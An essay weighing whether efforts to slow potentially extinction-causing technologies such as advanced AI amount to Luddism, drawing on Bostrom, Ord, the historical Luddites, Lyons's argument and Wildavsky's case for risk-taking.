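# Slowing a Technology That Could Kill Everyone: Legitimate Caution and Ordinary Opposition to Progress

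## What opposing progress means, and what the possibility of extinction changes

People who want to slow or stop a new technology have long been accused of opposing progress. Since the first nuclear weapons, some of them have had an unusual reason, which is that they think the technology might kill everyone. Whether the accusation still holds against them is a question of ethics as well as policy, and people now argue over it in debates about engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence.

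The argument often begins when one person asks for a halt to some technology because it might kill everyone, and another answers that people said the same of trains. Taken literally, the answer is doubtful. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting of rail travel could drive passengers insane, not that it could wipe out humanity. Usually, though, the remark about trains stands for a long history of alarm over inventions that turned out well. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 spells out a version that starts with Socrates, who thought books would weaken people's memory, and ends with a warning to distrust anyone who calls for a halt, though algon33 goes on to argue that many of the critics were right about the particular harm they named. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly lists the population bomb, peak oil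 and the energy crisis as catastrophes that never came. None of those three is a new technology that somebody wanted to stop, and the article, though sceptical, grants in passing that one technology does pose a risk to humanity's existence.

### Technology and progress

"Progress" can mean that people have more technical knowledge and tools, or that things are getting better. The charge of opposing progress depends on treating these as the same. Anyone who wants to stop a technology opposes progress in the first sense, more or less by definition, but the charge is a criticism only in the second sense. The two sides disagree about whether this particular technology would make things better, so calling every technical advance progress assumes the answer.

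Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that refusing to include a world-destroying machine in one's vision of a high-technology future is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She uses "Luddite" in the everyday sense of someone who opposes progress when it comes as technology. The sensible opposite of that attitude isn't approval of all technology, whether or not it brings progress.

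Everyone agrees about radioactive toothpaste, but Grace's conclusion from the comparison holds only for someone who already thinks the machine is likely to destroy the world. The cautious side can beg the question too, by calling the technology a doom machine before anyone has shown that it is one. Nor does distinguishing more technology from better lives answer the best argument for technology. A defender can accept the distinction and still say that more technology has usually brought better lives, which is a claim about history and needs a historical answer.

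The distinction does show that a person can want to stop one technology and speed up most others. Two of the best-known writers on human extinction hold a view close to this. The philosopher Toby Ord calls *The Precipice* (2020) an optimistic book, and in it he looks forward to a future made possible by innovations nobody has yet conceived. Bostrom (2013) writes in *Existential Risks FAQ* that the danger does not mean technological progress should stop, though it makes good sense to stop or delay some technologies, such as biological weapons.

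### Existential risk, and the ways of slowing down

The standard term for the danger is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced by sorting risks by how many people they reach and how badly they hurt each one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, unlike the thinning of the ozone layer, which people can survive, or a genocide, which kills its victims but is local. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines them as risks where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord uses a similar definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and gives two examples besides extinction, which are a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

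Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will become uninhabitable. The catastrophe is therefore premature extinction, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

A technology that kills everyone is a disaster on nearly any moral view, including one that counts only the people now alive. The wider class of existential catastrophes also includes the loss of humanity's potential, which can count against caution as well as for it. Bostrom's FAQ gives, as one reason for not halting progress, that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never become what it could have been. On his definition, a permanent ban could therefore belong in the same category as the disaster it was meant to prevent, though a ten-year delay would not.

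Calls to slow a technology can ask for different things. A slowdown lowers the pace of work, while a pause stops it for a time. A moratorium is a pause on a defined kind of work that the people doing it agree to or an authority imposes. Early researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, organised a moratorium on their own field and followed it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

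Grace uses "slowing down" loosely enough to cover three policies. Funders could put less money into a whole field. Researchers could move from riskier projects to less risky ones, which would slow the dangerous work but not necessarily the field as a whole. Or they could halt some category of work until they have strong grounds for thinking it safe. An ordinary pause ends on a set date, but this halt would end only when that condition is met, and Grace accepts that an intrinsically unsafe system might never meet it. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she also distinguishes delaying the start of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, from delaying the release of the finished model. Delaying release does little good if the danger arises during training.

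### Legitimate reasons, sufficient reasons, and whether slowing works

The possibility that a technology could kill everyone is a legitimate reason to slow it if it deserves weight in the decision, but that reason is sufficient only if it outweighs everything on the other side. For example, a small chance of a fatal side effect is a legitimate reason not to take a medicine, but patients with a serious illness rightly take it anyway.

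Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Say that a technology has a probability *p* of killing all eight billion people alive, that a year's delay would remove a fraction *r* of that risk, and that the same delay would cost 100,000 lives which the technology would have saved. Counting only expected deaths among people now living, the delay is worth having when

*p* × *r* × 8,000,000,000 > 100,000.

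If the risk is one in a million and the delay removes all of it, the left side is 8,000 expected lives saved, so the reason for delay is legitimate but outweighed. If the risk is one in a thousand and the delay removes a tenth of it, the left side is 800,000, which is enough to justify the delay. If the delay removes none of the risk because somebody else builds the same thing on the same day, the left side is zero however large *p* is.

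The sum is crude. It leaves out future generations and considers only the total, even though the gamble is with other people's lives. But it separates three questions that people confuse: whether there is a danger, whether the danger outweighs what would be lost by waiting, and whether waiting would reduce it. "You can't stop progress" is a claim about *r*. It may be true, but that wouldn't make the wish to stop backward or unreasonable, just as the difficulty of curing a disease doesn't make it foolish to want a cure. It does matter when deciding what to do, since a measure with no effect can't justify the harm it causes.

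Bostrom's five reasons against a general halt to technology can be sorted in this way. He argues that some technologies reduce the risks that come from nature or from other technologies; that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe; that people sometimes have aims besides reducing existential risk; that a great effort to halt progress would probably fail, and might increase the danger by causing conflict; and that there are ways to make humanity safer with less effort. The prediction of failure is about feasibility. The other four reasons concern what a halt would sacrifice, or what else the same effort could achieve. None of the five denies that a risk of extinction is a legitimate reason for a halt. All of them are about stopping technology in general, so each would need further argument before it counted against stopping a particular technology.

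### Judging a risk by what was known beforehand

People who use the reply about trains to show that past warnings were foolish also make the mistake of judging those warnings by how things turned out. A man who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver takes a one-in-six risk of death, even if he survives.

The cosmologist Martin Rees has used the Russian roulette comparison for decades. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) quotes him as saying that the gamble would be "blazingly foolish" unless the player valued life very little. In a letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), Rees applied the comparison to the Cold War. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at one stage of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Because there was no war, people now conventionally say that deterrence worked. Rees agrees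 that in a sense it did, but denies that this makes it a wise policy. He would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of a disaster killing hundreds of millions if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Someone else could decide that preventing an invasion was sufficient reason to take that risk, but the lucky outcome still wouldn't show that the gamble was wise.

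The principle applies even when the danger turns out never to have existed. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because decisions should depend on the probability that people can reasonably assign with the knowledge they have. His view doesn't imply that the test was wrong, since a small enough probability might have been worth accepting. Better knowledge of the physics removed this risk without any change to the bomb, and a pause might give people time to acquire such knowledge.

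Most people accept the principle that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made, but fail to apply it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students descriptions of medical decisions to rate from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. When the man survived, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85. When he died, they gave it −0.05, although the odds were the same and the students knew them. Across 140 matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher when the outcome was good 44% of the time, and higher when it was bad 9% of the time. Twenty students is a small sample, but each saw both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier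 answer, which would tend to hide the effect.

Outcomes can still serve as evidence, and Baron and Hershey allow them two proper uses. If an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision. And in a run of similar cases, the results reveal the odds. An episode from the Cuban crisis, which Ord recounts, is evidence of this second kind. The captain of a Soviet submarine, bombarded with small depth charges and out of contact with Moscow, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On three sister submarines, those two men's agreement would have been enough, but the commander of the flotilla happened to be aboard this one, and he refused. Kennedy can't be blamed for ignoring something he had no way of knowing, but later leaders can learn from the episode how easily such a confrontation slips out of control.

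A long history of failed warnings counts to some extent against the next one. If ten people had each warned of an independent one-in-six chance of extinction, the probability of surviving all ten would be about 16%. With twenty such warnings it would be under 3%, and an outside observer who saw humanity survive would have good reason to think the warners were exaggerating. But the warnings about trains and coffee houses don't belong in this count, because they were mostly about ordinary harms. Also, nobody survives to record an extinction warning that came true, so survivors will always look back on a clean record, whether the risks were tiny or large. How much they can infer from that record is disputed.

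People who urge caution must meet the same standard. A critic who opposed an invention only out of dislike, and turned out to be right, was lucky. Bostrom concedes that history is full of false predictions of doom, some of which looked scientific, and thinks they do damage by making sensible warnings seem silly. We also can't count the odds of disaster from a new technology as we can count the chambers of a revolver. Lofthouse reports Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance that humanity will not get through the next hundred years, a figure that covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Those are the odds of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet, but Ord's figure is one person's careful judgement.

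### Three positions

Luddism, as a general view, is the presumption that technical progress is bad for people. Those who hold it can object to a technology even if it doesn't threaten extinction, and they go much further than the English textile workers the view is named after.

The presumption for progress is the view that a new technology should go ahead unless its opponents prove it would cause serious harm. Its defenders point to how past inventions have improved human life and how many warnings proved unfounded.

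The extinction argument is that it may be right to slow a technology that might kill everyone, even if technical progress is good in general. People usually learn to handle dangerous inventions by trial and error, but as Ord stresses, there is no second chance after extinction.

Plenty of opposition fits none of these. A town may object to a factory because it fears air pollution, or workers may object to a machine because they fear lower wages. Such objections can be well or badly reasoned even when nobody's survival is at stake, so making an exception for extinction doesn't imply that every other objection is prejudice.

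Believers in the presumption and believers in the exception could agree on nearly everything so far and still disagree about what to do. One disagreement is about evidence. Requiring proof of harm is reasonable when the harm can be observed and corrected. The requirement is much harder to defend when the proof would be the catastrophe itself, but without it anyone could block anything by imagining the worst. The two sides also disagree about what is lost through delay and who bears the loss, and about how technology behaves when somebody tries to slow it. In Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, one contributor describes this last disagreement, in what the contributor admits is a massive oversimplification. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable,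 so their full effort to slow it might gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. Enthusiasts for progress see it as fragile and in need of constant protection. A pause therefore looks like a small, temporary loss to effective altruists, while enthusiasts wonder whether the work would ever start again.

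## The case against technical progress in general

The English textile workers who gave Luddism its name had particular grievances, which differed from one county to the next. They didn't hold that technical progress is bad for people. Between 1811 and 1816 they broke machines in the Midlands and the north, and they signed their threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a probably legendary apprentice said to have smashed his knitting frame with a hammer when his master told him to adjust it.

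### What the Luddites wanted

In Nottinghamshire the quarrel was over pay and quality. Framework knitters made stockings on frames that most of them rented, and merchants known as hosiers paid them by the piece. A good stocking came off the frame as a tube. On a wider frame, a worker could knit a flat sheet, cut it up and sew the pieces into stockings. This took less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices with little training. The knitters called these "cut-ups" shoddy and said they would ruin the trade. They did not object to the wide frame itself. Randall (2006) points out in *Engines of Mischief* that knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons and lace without dispute.

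The knitters were just as selective about what they broke. At the village of Arnold in early 1811, they removed the jack-wires from frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. They smashed fifty frames there in March, after the hosiers refused to compromise. In November a party forced its way into a hosier's house at Bulwell and destroyed his furniture and all his wide frames, but left the standard frames alone. A declaration of 1 January 1812, published in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, lists the frames the knitters intended to break. They targeted some for making "spurious articles", but also threatened any frame, of any design, whose owner paid less than the agreed price or didn't pay in coin.

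The violence rose and fell with the negotiations. The hosiers recommended a return to the old prices in March 1811, and the peace seems to have lasted through the summer. They made further concessions that winter, and attacks became less frequent until it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the agreement.

Further north, the workers did object to the machines themselves. The Yorkshire croppers were skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, and the new shearing frame threatened to abolish their trade. At Honley, one owner had already taken his shearing frame apart because he feared them, but they smashed it anyway and left his other shears undamaged. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked factories with power looms, and rioters burned down a mill near Bolton with about 170 looms inside.

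The Luddites objected to particular machines or to how they were used, not to machines in general. The croppers and weavers wanted the machines that threatened their jobs gone, whoever owned them. The knitters better fit the now common view, repeated in an article in The Conversation, that the Luddites objected only to what wealthy industrialists were doing with technology. Randall attributes the Luddites' reputation for blind hostility to technology mainly to Victorian industrialists' pride in their own success.

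The Luddites' motives weren't all admirable either. They broke some frames because women worked them, and in April 1812 Yorkshire Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged after trials at York in January 1813. Even a good objection to Horsfall's machines wouldn't have justified killing him, but the killing doesn't show that the croppers' objection was wrong.

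### Whether they were right about their own losses

The evidence is clearest for the handloom weavers. They had benefited from earlier machines, which spun large amounts of cheap yarn for them to weave. Their number grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to a peak of 240,000 in 1820. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, calls the 1790s their "golden age" and argues that their high earnings brought it to an end. Those earnings made it more profitable to save weavers' labour, so manufacturers could use even fairly crude power looms commercially. The looms then made the weavers' skills less valuable.

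Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cotton weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery was bound to benefit workers, but changed his mind after the collapse in weaving. Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade because the new looms needed few people and, according to an article in Diplomatic Courier, the British economy created too few other well-paid jobs until the railways took off in the 1830s.

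The power loom can't explain all of this fall, though. By Randall's account, it only became economically viable for coarse calico in 1811, five years after the fall began, and the number of hand weavers kept rising until 1820. More people were competing for the work, and the wartime trade blockade had closed American ports to British ships. The weavers who attacked the mills in 1812 were right that the looms threatened their trade, but much of that harm was still to come, and other causes accounted for much of their hardship at the time.

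Weavers gained when spinning was mechanised, and the same workers lost when weaving was, according to a summary by the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at MIT. Their history contradicts any general theory that machines are always good or always bad for workers.

Losing a livelihood is a legitimate reason to oppose a machine. Whether it is sufficient depends on what everyone else gains, and a great many people gained from cheap cloth. But customers' savings don't help a weaver who has lost his work unless someone passes part of them on to him. In 1812 the framework knitters asked Parliament for regulation and collected over 10,000 signatures in a matter of days, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. Wool workers in Leeds had also petitioned peacefully in 1786, complaining that scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning, had put thousands out of work (*Leeds Woollen Workers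 Petition, 1786*, Modern History Sourcebook). Someone could reasonably decide in favour of the machines, but the workers' complaints were still reasoned, and they had nothing to do with human survival.

### Neo-Luddism

Some critics in the late twentieth century deliberately took the Luddites' name. In 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto". Sale, in *Neo-Luddites and Lessons from the Luddites*, traces her interest in the Luddites to people who had suffered from nuclear radiation, pesticides, asbestos, birth-control devices and drugs, all introduced as advances. They had begun to doubt progress itself and to see the products that injured them as "symptoms of a whole system gone awry". Neo-Luddites wanted to protect their families and communities from that system, and many had clear ideas about what should replace it. *Look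 Out for the Luddite Label* (1997), a column in MIT Technology Review, lists some of them, including organic farming, renewable energy, local economies, and simple tools where they work better than complicated ones. The column denies that neo-Luddites opposed technology as such, citing the writer Wendell Berry, who described traditional farm implements in loving detail. It also objects to the use of the word "Luddite" to keep critics out of policy debates.

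Glendinning's evidence is strong against asbestos but weaker against the technological system as a whole, because people whom technology has injured aren't a fair sample of everyone it has affected. Their injuries may still have had a common cause. If a company profits by selling a product before anyone knows its effects, and other people suffer the harm, the same thing will keep happening with new products. That would be a fault in how societies adopt technology, and better testing or stricter liability might correct it. Anyone who presumes against technical progress in general has to show that mistakes will accumulate faster than such measures can correct them.

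### Lyons's argument

The philosopher Dan Lyons tried to show in *Are Luddites Confused?* (*Inquiry*, 1979) that Luddism deserves serious debate, but he didn't claim to have proved the view true. The Luddism he defends is a general presumption against technical progress, and it implies that inventing something new is no real achievement in itself. Lecture notes on the paper from the College of Charleston set out his argument step by step, with his examples.

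Lyons rejects the familiar claim that technology is neutral and that only the people who misuse it deserve blame. He argues that power is good or bad in a given setting according to how its owner is likely to use it. Speed, for example, is a defect in a blind horse. An eight-year-old with a car might drive a sick person to hospital, but a bad result is far more likely, so it's bad for the child to have the car even before he drives it.

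This is a sensible way to value a power, except that it should take account of how bad the outcomes are as well as how likely. If a thousand laboratories learned to make a deadly virus and 999 of them used the skill only to develop vaccines, the likely use would be good, but it could still be a terrible skill to spread. The principle also doesn't favour either side yet, because it implies that the car is a good thing for a competent adult to have. To justify Luddism, Lyons needs to show that humanity is more like the child than the adult.

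He argues for this by distinguishing "know-how", the skill to get a particular result, from "know-whether", the wisdom to judge if the result is worth having. Know-whether means foreseeing all the relevant consequences and caring about the people they affect. Lyons imagines a student who learns karate, grows overconfident, picks a fight with a man who has a gun, and dies. The student knew the safest way to fight an armed man, but he didn't know that he shouldn't fight one. Lyons blames the karate, because without it the student would never have been tempted to fight.

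Lyons thinks know-how tends to pull ahead of wisdom because specialists can advance know-how quickly by ignoring everything outside their speciality, while people show no noticeable progress in wisdom. His real-life example is a scientist who imported ferocious African bees. The scientist took fifty times more care than anyone had before, but the job needed a hundred times more. According to a later version of the *Are Luddites Confused?* notes, the bees escaped and killed livestock and people, and the scientist was promoted. In other words, standards of care rise, but slowly, and a new technology can require a sudden leap.

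The karate story illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it holds for technology. To know whether karate is bad for students in general, we'd have to count the ones who got fit or learned to walk away from fights. Lyons also overstates his case in saying that wisdom makes no noticeable progress. The biologists who paused their own work on recombinant DNA were trying to apply know-whether before an accident could force them to. Know-how can even supply know-whether, since nobody could have discovered that the ozone layer was thinning without instruments to measure it. It does seem right, though, that finding out how to build something is usually easier than finding out everything that will follow from building it. The second nearly always lags behind the first, and how much that matters depends on what can go wrong in the meantime.

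### Blind change and the watch

The rest of the argument concerns effects that nobody foresees. There are more ways for an organised system to get worse than to get better. A blind man who pokes a screwdriver into a watch to repair it will probably damage it. Lyons thinks the unforeseen effects of a powerful technology act on nature and society in the same way, so some will be good but more will be bad.

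He adds that modern technologies are so powerful that their unforeseen effects far outweigh the foreseen ones. People expected cars to give them mobility, but nobody predicted what cars would do to the family, the city, the atmosphere, or politics in the Middle East. If the foreseen effects are good but small, and the unforeseen ones are large and mostly bad, further technology will probably do more harm than good.

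The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it depends on what share of the unforeseen effects are bad. Suppose an invention's foreseen benefits are worth 10 and its unforeseen effects, good and bad together, amount to 100. If 52 of those 100 are bad and 48 good, they do a net harm of 4, and the invention still comes out 6 ahead. If 60 are bad and 40 good, the net harm is 20, and the invention comes out 10 behind. It breaks even when 55 are bad. Lyons gives a reason to expect that more than 50 are bad, but we can't tell from the comparison with a watch whether the number exceeds 55. We can't tell from the example of cars either, since it shows only that the unforeseen effects were large.

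Comparing the world before modern technology to a watch also makes that world look better than it was. A watch starts out in perfect working order, so nearly any change will make it worse. A society in which many children die of infections is more like a watch that already keeps bad time.

But the watch is in danger mainly because the blind man can't see what his screwdriver has done. People can often see what an invention has done, and they can then keep it or get rid of it. Suppose nine out of ten inventions each do one unit of harm a year, and the tenth does one unit of good. If people keep all ten, they lose eight units every year. If they get rid of the nine harmful ones after a year, they are down eight units but gain one every year after that. They break even at the end of the ninth year and are better off from then on. So invention in general can be worthwhile even if most inventions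 are harmful, provided people notice the harm and can stop it.

Lyons anticipated part of this objection. He considers three reasons to hope that half-blind meddling won't turn out so badly. The first two are that human interventions are tiny compared with the systems they disturb, and that those systems are resilient. He replies that modern interventions are too strong and too sudden for nature to have evolved a response, so they will eventually overwhelm it. The third is that people will notice the damage and repair it, but he objects that repairs are half-blind too. People brought mongooses to Hawaii to kill the rats that earlier arrivals had introduced, but mongooses feed by day and rats by night, and the mongooses wiped out several bird species instead.

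The mongoose example is a good argument against repairing one intervention with another, but a weaker one against simply stopping. A company that withdraws a dangerous drug isn't adding anything new to the system. Lyons's two most telling examples, the bees and the mongooses, also both involve animals that breed, so nobody could withdraw them the way a company withdraws a drug.

Even when people can stop a bad invention, it may harm them first. In the invented example, people put up with a year of harm from nine bad inventions before getting rid of them, and the people who prompted Glendinning's manifesto suffered such harm in reality. The case for testing products earlier and compensating the people they hurt is strong, but there isn't yet a case for presuming that the next invention will be bad.

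### Counting misery

Lyons doubts the obvious reply to his argument, that people are much better off than they were before modern science, because he counts miserable people and not their share of the population. If one family has three children, two of whom lead miserable lives, and another has twelve, four of whom do, the proportion falls from two-thirds to one-third but the number doubles. Lyons doesn't think the second family represents an improvement. Similarly, he points out that more people live without electricity now than when nobody had it.

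The absolute number does matter, and a falling percentage doesn't help the four children. But if only misery counts, the eight happy children in the second family count for nothing. The best number of miserable people is then zero, and the surest way to reach it is to have no people. Anyone who opposes technology because it might kill everyone can't use this count, because extinction would then be an improvement. Once happy lives count too, critics of technology have to use historical evidence to answer the reply that people are better off. The electricity figure is weaker still, because people didn't feel deprived of electricity before anyone had invented it.

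Lyons also answers the claim that people are better off by pointing out that humanity can now annihilate itself. Earlier generations never faced this predicament, and in Lyons's view it worsens people's position even if the disaster never happens. This argument doesn't depend on how many people are miserable.

### The part of the argument that survives

The possibility of annihilation also limits the best objection to Lyons, which is that people can keep the good inventions and drop the bad ones. They can do this only if they survive and the bad ones can be dropped. If people in the example of the ten inventions can get rid of eight of the harmful ones after a year but are stuck with the ninth, its harm cancels the benefit of the good one from then on, and they never make up the eight units they lost in the first year. If the ninth kills everyone, there can be no later benefits to offset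 the loss.

People often learn how to build a technology before they know whether they should, and experience usually settles the question. If the technology could kill everyone, they would need the answer before they found out what it does. Lyons's remark that "superhuman" powers "go sour with merely human wisdom" exaggerates the danger of bicycles and antibiotics, but it's a fair warning about any invention whose first serious failure would kill everyone.

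The surviving premise is much narrower than Luddism. It doesn't apply to the stocking frame or the power loom, which did serious harm but left people able to change course. It also can't show that a particular technology is likely to fail in a way people can't reverse, because that takes evidence about the technology itself. And it doesn't settle how much good inventions have outweighed bad ones up to now.

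## The case for a presumption in favour of new technology

Over two centuries of rapid invention, people came to live longer and suffer less from accidents and disease, although Lyons expected most unforeseen effects of technology to be bad. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought these gains were no coincidence. He argued that societies become safer by taking risks, and that those determined to avoid every danger in advance will end up less safe. If he was right, anyone who wants to stop a technology should have to prove that it would do serious harm, because stopping it is dangerous too.

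### How taking risks could make people safer

Wildavsky was already defending this idea in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident refuted his earlier thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". People had become reluctant to face almost every kind of risk, and he thought this was more likely due to a change in their perceptions than to so many dangers growing so quickly. That's a fair point about the general mood, but it doesn't show whether a particular reactor is safe.

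Wildavsky set out his full theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it, usually through a central regulator. Resilience means letting many people try things and getting better at recovering from whatever goes wrong. According to the sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky favoured anticipation only where people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. If they lack either, he thought prevention could easily do more harm than good.

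Wildavsky had two main reasons for favouring new technology. Nobody can be certain beforehand what a new technology will do, and the same technology often brings both safety and harm. A vaccine, for example, may protect millions of people and make a few ill. A regulator who forbids whatever might be harmful will therefore forbid some things that would have saved lives, and nobody will find out, because people discover the benefits only through use. Wildavsky called this policy "trial without error" and wanted regulators to weigh net benefit instead.

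He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays safe only if its parts take risks. Suppose twenty towns each try a different way of purifying water, and people in one of them fall ill. The other nineteen learn what to avoid, and all twenty can copy the method that worked best. If a regulator had made every town wait for proof that its method was safe, none of them would have improved their water. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, an admiring review of the book, describes this process as many people making small forays into the unknown, some of whom come to grief.

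The people harmed by a new technology may not be the ones who benefit, as with the handloom weavers. Wildavsky admitted that he was concerned more with total benefits and harms than with who received them, and Short objects that vague future benefits won't reassure people whose lives other people's errors may damage. Compensation would help, but Wildavsky was hostile to the American system for providing it, complaining that fear of lawsuits made doctors order unnecessary tests and kept new products off the market. Katzman (1988), in a mostly favourable review of *Searching for Safety*, finds this hostility surprising, because compensating victims after an accident is a form of resilience and may make the public more willing to accept a new technology.

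Wildavsky's other main claim was that wealth makes people safer, so a rule that slows economic growth can kill people whom nobody identifies. Wildavsky (1980) wrote in *Richer is Safer* that between 1870 and 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth, "except possibly at the highest levels", came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. The 1981 version added figures from the United Kingdom, where people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age.

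The British figures are weaker evidence than they look, since illness also makes people poor. The historical claim is hard to deny as a broad average. Katzman accepts it but doubts that it holds for each further increase in wealth. Utah was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy, and the United States had higher infant mortality than most industrialised countries. Wildavsky himself makes an exception for the highest levels of wealth, which matters because the richest societies tend to develop the most advanced technologies.

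It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from leaving people free to experiment. Wildavsky reasoned that since society gets safer while new hazards keep appearing, the new things must save more lives than they take. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often because governments trying to anticipate trouble were monitoring public health. Even if inventions have been very beneficial overall, some may have done far more harm than good. A presumption based on the average is a sensible starting point when people know nothing else about an invention, but it should carry less weight as they learn more.

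The rule of sacrifice has a limit, because the nineteen towns can learn from the twentieth only if its mistake doesn't poison all of them. Wildavsky made the same point about backup systems, which work only as long as each part fails independently of the others. A technology that could kill everyone doesn't meet that condition. His advice to prefer resilience when people can't predict what will happen also has a gap, because they may be unable to predict an extinction and equally unable to recover from it.

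According to the publisher's summary of his book, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm instead of relying on resilience. So someone can accept nearly all of his argument about water purifiers, medicines and power stations and still make an exception for a technology that might kill everyone.

### The freedom to innovate and its opponents

The philosopher Max More turned similar ideas into a rule he called the proactionary principle. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which allows people to act against a serious danger before it is proven. More holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity. He argues that anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the danger by the available science rather than public alarm, and should count all the losses the restriction would cause, including benefits that people would never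 receive. He also wants restrictions to be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm, so his principle could support severe limits on a technology that had a substantial chance of killing everyone.

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation who taught at Harvard, argues in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people usually resist a new technology because they expect to lose by it, not just because it is new, and that established industries often organise the opposition. American dairy producers, for example, campaigned for taxes and restrictions on margarine.

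Juma's history is a good reason to check who gains from a warning. But margarine manufacturers had as much reason to call their product wholesome as dairymen had to call it dangerous, and neither motive shows whether it was good to eat. An extinction warning also fits the pattern badly, because a dairy farmer could hope to outlast margarine but no business would survive human extinction. Someone could still exaggerate the risk of extinction to hold back a competitor, so the motive is worth checking there too.

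The American investor Marc Andreessen makes the bluntest argument against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI from existing when it would have saved people is a form of murder. The first claim could well be true and deserves weight in any decision, although the number of deaths has to be calculated separately. In the second, he assumes that the AI would not kill more people than it saved. If holding back a technology that would have saved lives is murder, then hurrying one that ends lives presumably is too. Calling delay murder therefore adds nothing to the case for speed until someone has shown which kind of technology AI is.

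### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give a Luddite Award for the year's worst ideas about technology. ITIF (2015) listed ten nominees and described "neo-Luddites" as people seeking a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The nominees included "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, states that banned red light cameras, governments that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels.

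ITIF (2016) announced in January that AI alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27% of a public vote, and it singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite and called them pioneers of science and technology. He even thought it hard to name anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe. He objected that talk of doomsday frightened the public and policymakers, which could reduce support for research and delay the benefits.

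Atkinson's reasons all concern the effects of the warning. Losing research money does real harm if the warning is false, but if it's true, putting less money into the dangerous kind of AI may be what people need. These reasons therefore can't show that the warning belongs on the list unless someone first shows that it is mistaken.

The list also treats very different mistakes as alike. Ohio can reverse its decision on red light cameras, whether it bans them or keeps them. If we are too cautious about a technology that could kill everyone, we can loosen the restrictions later, but we can't undo extinction. Hawking's warning about AI is therefore different in kind from a dispute over taxis, even if he was wrong.

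The previous year's award had gone to American states that stopped the car company Tesla from selling directly to customers. Musk runs Tesla, so within a year he went from being a victim of Luddism to being one of its supposed leaders. This was because he had criticised one technology, though his view of technology in general had hardly changed. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post from a computing society, objects to the awards altogether on the grounds that not all innovation is good.

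Critics of technology have added to the confusion by using the language of extinction loosely. The Daily Economy's *The Radicalization of Modern Tech Criticism* includes "existential threat" among the phrases of a "technopanic", its word for exaggerated fear of technology. But the threats it describes are a "jobless future" and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. An irreversible loss of independent thought might be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but neither threat means that everyone dies. Readers who often see the phrase in arguments about jobs may reasonably stop taking it literally.

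### Alarms that came to nothing

Many people dismiss extinction warnings because earlier alarms now look absurd. In an essay on Luddism, the entrepreneur Erik Torenberg lists fears that the wind would permanently stretch cyclists' faces, that the constant turning of the wheels would drive them insane, and that novels would make children violent. He gives no sources for these stories, and one of his other examples isn't really an alarm. The person who asked what would happen if Maine and Texas had nothing to say to each other by telegraph was doubting that the invention would be useful.

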